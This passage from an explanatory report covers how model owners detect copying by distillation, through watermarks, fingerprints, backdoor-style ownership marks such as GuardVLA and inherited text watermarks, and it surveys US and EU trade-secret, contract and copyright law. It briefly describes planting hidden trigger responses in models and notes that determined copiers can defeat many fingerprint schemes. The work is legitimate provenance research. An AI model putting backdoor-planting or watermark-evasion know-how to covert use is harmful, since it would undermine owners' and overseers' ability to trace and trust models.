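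A student model can learn a mark only if the mark repeats. In another version, the robot's state selected one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed changes to the starting noise, and the AUC after distillation was 0.74 to 0.87. But this version is easier to notice, because it changes the distribution of the noise, and it has far fewer distinct keys. The owner therefore faces a trade-off, since the features that hide a mark from customers also keep it out of their surrogates.

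### Fingerprints and planted responses

A fingerprint is a set of unusual inputs for which the owner knows the original model's answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it may be a copy. To protect innocent developers, *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) requires that an independently trained model be unlikely to give the expected answer to any of the inputs.

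Suppose an owner has 20 fingerprints and accuses anyone whose model matches at least eight. The chance of falsely accusing someone with an independent model is about 0.04% if such models match each fingerprint 10% of the time, but 58% if they match 40% of the time. Two companies that fine-tuned the same open model could easily share unusual answers, so the owner has to measure the matching rate on that open model and its other descendants.

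This test works poorly on robot controllers, even those without a common ancestor. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that different models often perform the same task with very similar movements. Their method, GuardVLA, therefore plants a response during training by hiding a secret message in slight pixel changes to the training images. To check a suspect model, the auditor replaces two of its internal parts with specially trained ones, which return the probability that the model is marked.

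On three action models, this probability was at least 99.7% for marked versions and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. It stayed near 100% when the researchers fine-tuned marked models on other tasks or with fewer cameras. The mark also survived a form of distillation, but the student model learned from the original's internal representations as well as its actions. An API customer sees only the actions, so the result doesn't show that a surrogate trained through an API would carry the mark.

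An earlier design of the detector could have led to a false accusation, because it gave one official, unmarked model a 98% probability of being marked. The final design corrected this, but a court would want tests on many more innocent models. The court would also have to make the suspect open its model to the auditor's parts, since a rival is unlikely to volunteer.

Some fingerprints planted in language models survive retraining much better than others. *DNF* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, the success rate of one set, HashChain, fell to 0%, while that of another, IF, stayed at 100%. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of IF unreliable after fine-tuning on other data. An owner should therefore test its own fingerprints on several retrained versions of its model rather than rely on published survival rates.

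For planner models, *SIF* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead alters an image so that the original model's normal-looking answer contains a statistical signal. Making one such image takes about six minutes on a single high-end graphics card, and the owner can reuse it. The method is most useful against stolen weights, because a surrogate trained on ordinary workbench pictures is unlikely to reproduce the original's reaction to an altered one.

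### Tests for inherited training data

An owner can also look for traces of its data in the suspect model, for instance with the membership test described earlier. According to *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025), an innocent model is hardest to clear when it was trained on separate data that closely resembles the owner's. In robotics, this could be a competitor's model trained on its own recordings of the same kind of arm doing the same job.

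A surrogate's training data includes the API's answers, so the provider can use the coin toss suggested earlier for demonstrations. A flow-matching server draws two chunks for a query, sends one at random and keeps the other secret. Later, the provider shows the logged image to the suspect model and checks which chunk its answer is closer to. If the suspect never learned from the API's answers, its answer is equally likely to be closer to either chunk. The probability of it matching the sent chunk in at least 5,200 of 10,000 pairs would then be about three in 100,000.

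Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot model. It could fail if the surrogate has learned only the average movement for each scene, and further training on other data should weaken the signal. The owner also needs to query the suspect model directly, because watching its robot in a different room wouldn't reproduce the logged images.

### Do watermarks in text survive distillation?

Language models give a more encouraging answer. A common kind of watermark uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains g green ones, the test computes

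z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

If half the vocabulary is green, a text with 560 green tokens out of 1,000 has a z-score of 3.8. A score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A student model trained on such text can learn the same preference for green tokens, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

How well this works depends on how many preceding tokens set the rule. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs, then checked a million tokens of the student's own text for the watermark. They did this with a green-list watermark and with SynthID-Text, which Google uses for Gemini. The table gives the typical p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no watermark.

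| Preceding tokens that set the rule | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | Below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A rule that depends on three preceding tokens has so many cases that the student is rarely trained on the same one twice. These figures come from one teacher and one student, so they may not hold for every setup.

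Newer marks are designed to pass from the original model to its copy. After fine-tuning a student model on answers to 674 problems, *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a better balance between text quality and detection of the mark in the student than green lists achieve. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) passed on a mark through scores alone, with no text for the student to imitate, and could still detect it after further training. This method would cover a copier who uses a hosted model only to grade answers.

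Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the watermark is based on SynthID-Text and applies by default to models released after 2 August 2026. By 8 November, Anthropic had also listed it for some older models, including their API output. The company doesn't disclose how many preceding tokens determine which next tokens the watermark favors, so outsiders can't tell whether a model trained on Claude's output would be likely to inherit the watermark.

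An inherited watermark shows that a model learned from marked text, but the developer may have found that text on the web. Separate keys for each customer would narrow down the source, though a customer could still have published the answers it received. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that the test can also mislead, because a suspect model shown marked text may repeat green phrases from it. According to *DITTO* (2025), a third party can also imitate another company's mark. A negative result doesn't clear a suspect either, because a determined copier can defeat many of these checks. Pan and colleagues found this for inherited watermarks, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found it for ten fingerprint schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

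How well a text watermark works on a robot planner's output also depends on the type of answer. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another such watermark, explains that the mark has little effect where one token is almost certain. A written plan can be worded in different ways, but image coordinates and tool calls leave very little room for variation.

| Evidence | Access to the suspect | Main risk of false accusation | After further training | After distillation from answers |
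|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNoCo | Recording of the robot | Too few unmarked runs to set the threshold | Untested | Probably lost |
| Marked starting noise | Motor commands | Trying many keys | Survived fine-tuning | Lost in tests |
| Fingerprints | Queries, or internal parts for GuardVLA | Models with a common ancestor | From 0% to 100%, depending on the method | Doubtful |
| Paired answers or demonstrations | Queries with logged images | Similar data, if the owner didn't randomise | Probably weaker | Plausible but untested on robots |
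| Text watermark | Text from the suspect | Marked text from the web | Detectable in one 2026 study | Survives in some designs |

### Trade secrets in the United States

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights and training methods of leading models easily qualify, but finds it harder to determine whether answers from a public API do.

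The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that the rival obtained the secret by improper means. The definition of improper means in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(6) includes theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. A customer who studies a service by using it can therefore argue that this is lawful reverse engineering.

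*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a commentary by legallayer, argues that a customer loses this defence by knowingly breaking a term against distillation, and that getting around access controls counts as improper means. The second point is stronger because using false accounts involves misrepresentation. The first is open to the objection that a promise not to train a competitor isn't a promise to keep anything secret, especially if the customer is allowed to show the answers to others.

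The closest decided case is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request them one at a time. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held in 2020 that collecting so many could be improper even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. An API provider can argue that mass querying of its model is similar. But the quotes came straight from Compulife's secret database, whereas a motor command isn't stored in a model's weights.

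In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in February 2025, a medical AI company accused a rival of extracting secrets by prompting its language model, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law. The complaint claimed misappropriation and breach of contract. The case could have addressed more directly whether such extraction is lawful reverse engineering, but it doesn't appear to have led to a ruling on that question.

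Proving that the rival used the secret is a separate requirement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed xAI's claims for the second time. The case involved former employees, not an API, and failed because the company hadn't adequately alleged that OpenAI itself misappropriated xAI's trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that xAI would next have had to show that a stolen file influenced something inside OpenAI's model. The technical tests above could help show such influence.

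### Trade secrets in the European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) defines a secret similarly and also permits reverse engineering. Article 3 allows a person to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn. The directive's introduction says that a contract can restrict reverse engineering, but other laws may limit such contracts.

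An owner who proves misappropriation can also take legal action over products that benefit significantly from the trade secret. These could include robots running a copied model, if the seller knew or should have known that the secret was used unlawfully. A court can order the seller to stop selling them, which may be worth more to the owner than damages.

### Contracts

Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. A contract claim is often simpler than a trade-secret claim, because the owner doesn't have to prove that the answers were secret. In 2022, a federal court in California found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement because it scraped profiles and its contractors created false accounts.

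Such terms usually bind only the customer who agreed to them, not a company that buys logs of that customer's conversations. The owner may also struggle to prove a breach, which is a good reason to put a right of audit in the contract. Without one, the tests that need motor commands or internal access may have to wait for a court order.

American courts don't always enforce limits on copying. In 2024, a judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data over scraped public posts, partly because federal copyright law left control over that copying to X's users. Other courts, including a federal appeals court in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

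The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that a website can restrict the use of its data by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects the data. However, EU law gives a lawful user of a program the right to study how it works, and a contract can't remove that right. The court applied this rule in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), but the user in that case had a licensed copy of the program, and an API customer never receives a copy.

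### Copyright in outputs and weights

Copyright gives the owner of a robot model little protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author. No person chooses the 350 numbers in an action chunk, and their function is to move an arm. EU law raises the same difficulty because it requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. A planner's written answers look more like the works copyright usually protects, but they also lack a human author unless a person contributed enough of the expression.

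A developer can argue that copyright covers a model's weights because they resemble compiled software and reflect the developer's choices of data and architecture. Opponents can answer that an automatic process set the weights and that copyright doesn't cover a method of operation. Even if copyright did cover weights, it would help mainly against someone who copied the file, because a surrogate can behave like the original with completely different weights.

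Recordings of demonstrations may have some protection as video. The EU's database right also protects investment in collecting data, but the Court of Justice decided in 2004 that it doesn't cover investment in creating the data. A company that pays people to steer robots is arguably creating its data, so the right may not apply.

No court appears to have settled these questions:

- Does collecting answers in breach of an API's terms count as improper means, or is it still lawful reverse engineering?
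- Does a surrogate use the secret in the original's weights if its developer never saw them?
- Is a hosted model a product available to the public under the EU directive?
- Can a US provider use a contract to control outputs that have no copyright?
- Do a model's weights have copyright in the United States or the EU?
- Is a statistical test, such as a watermark or paired answers, enough to prove that one robot model is a copy of another?
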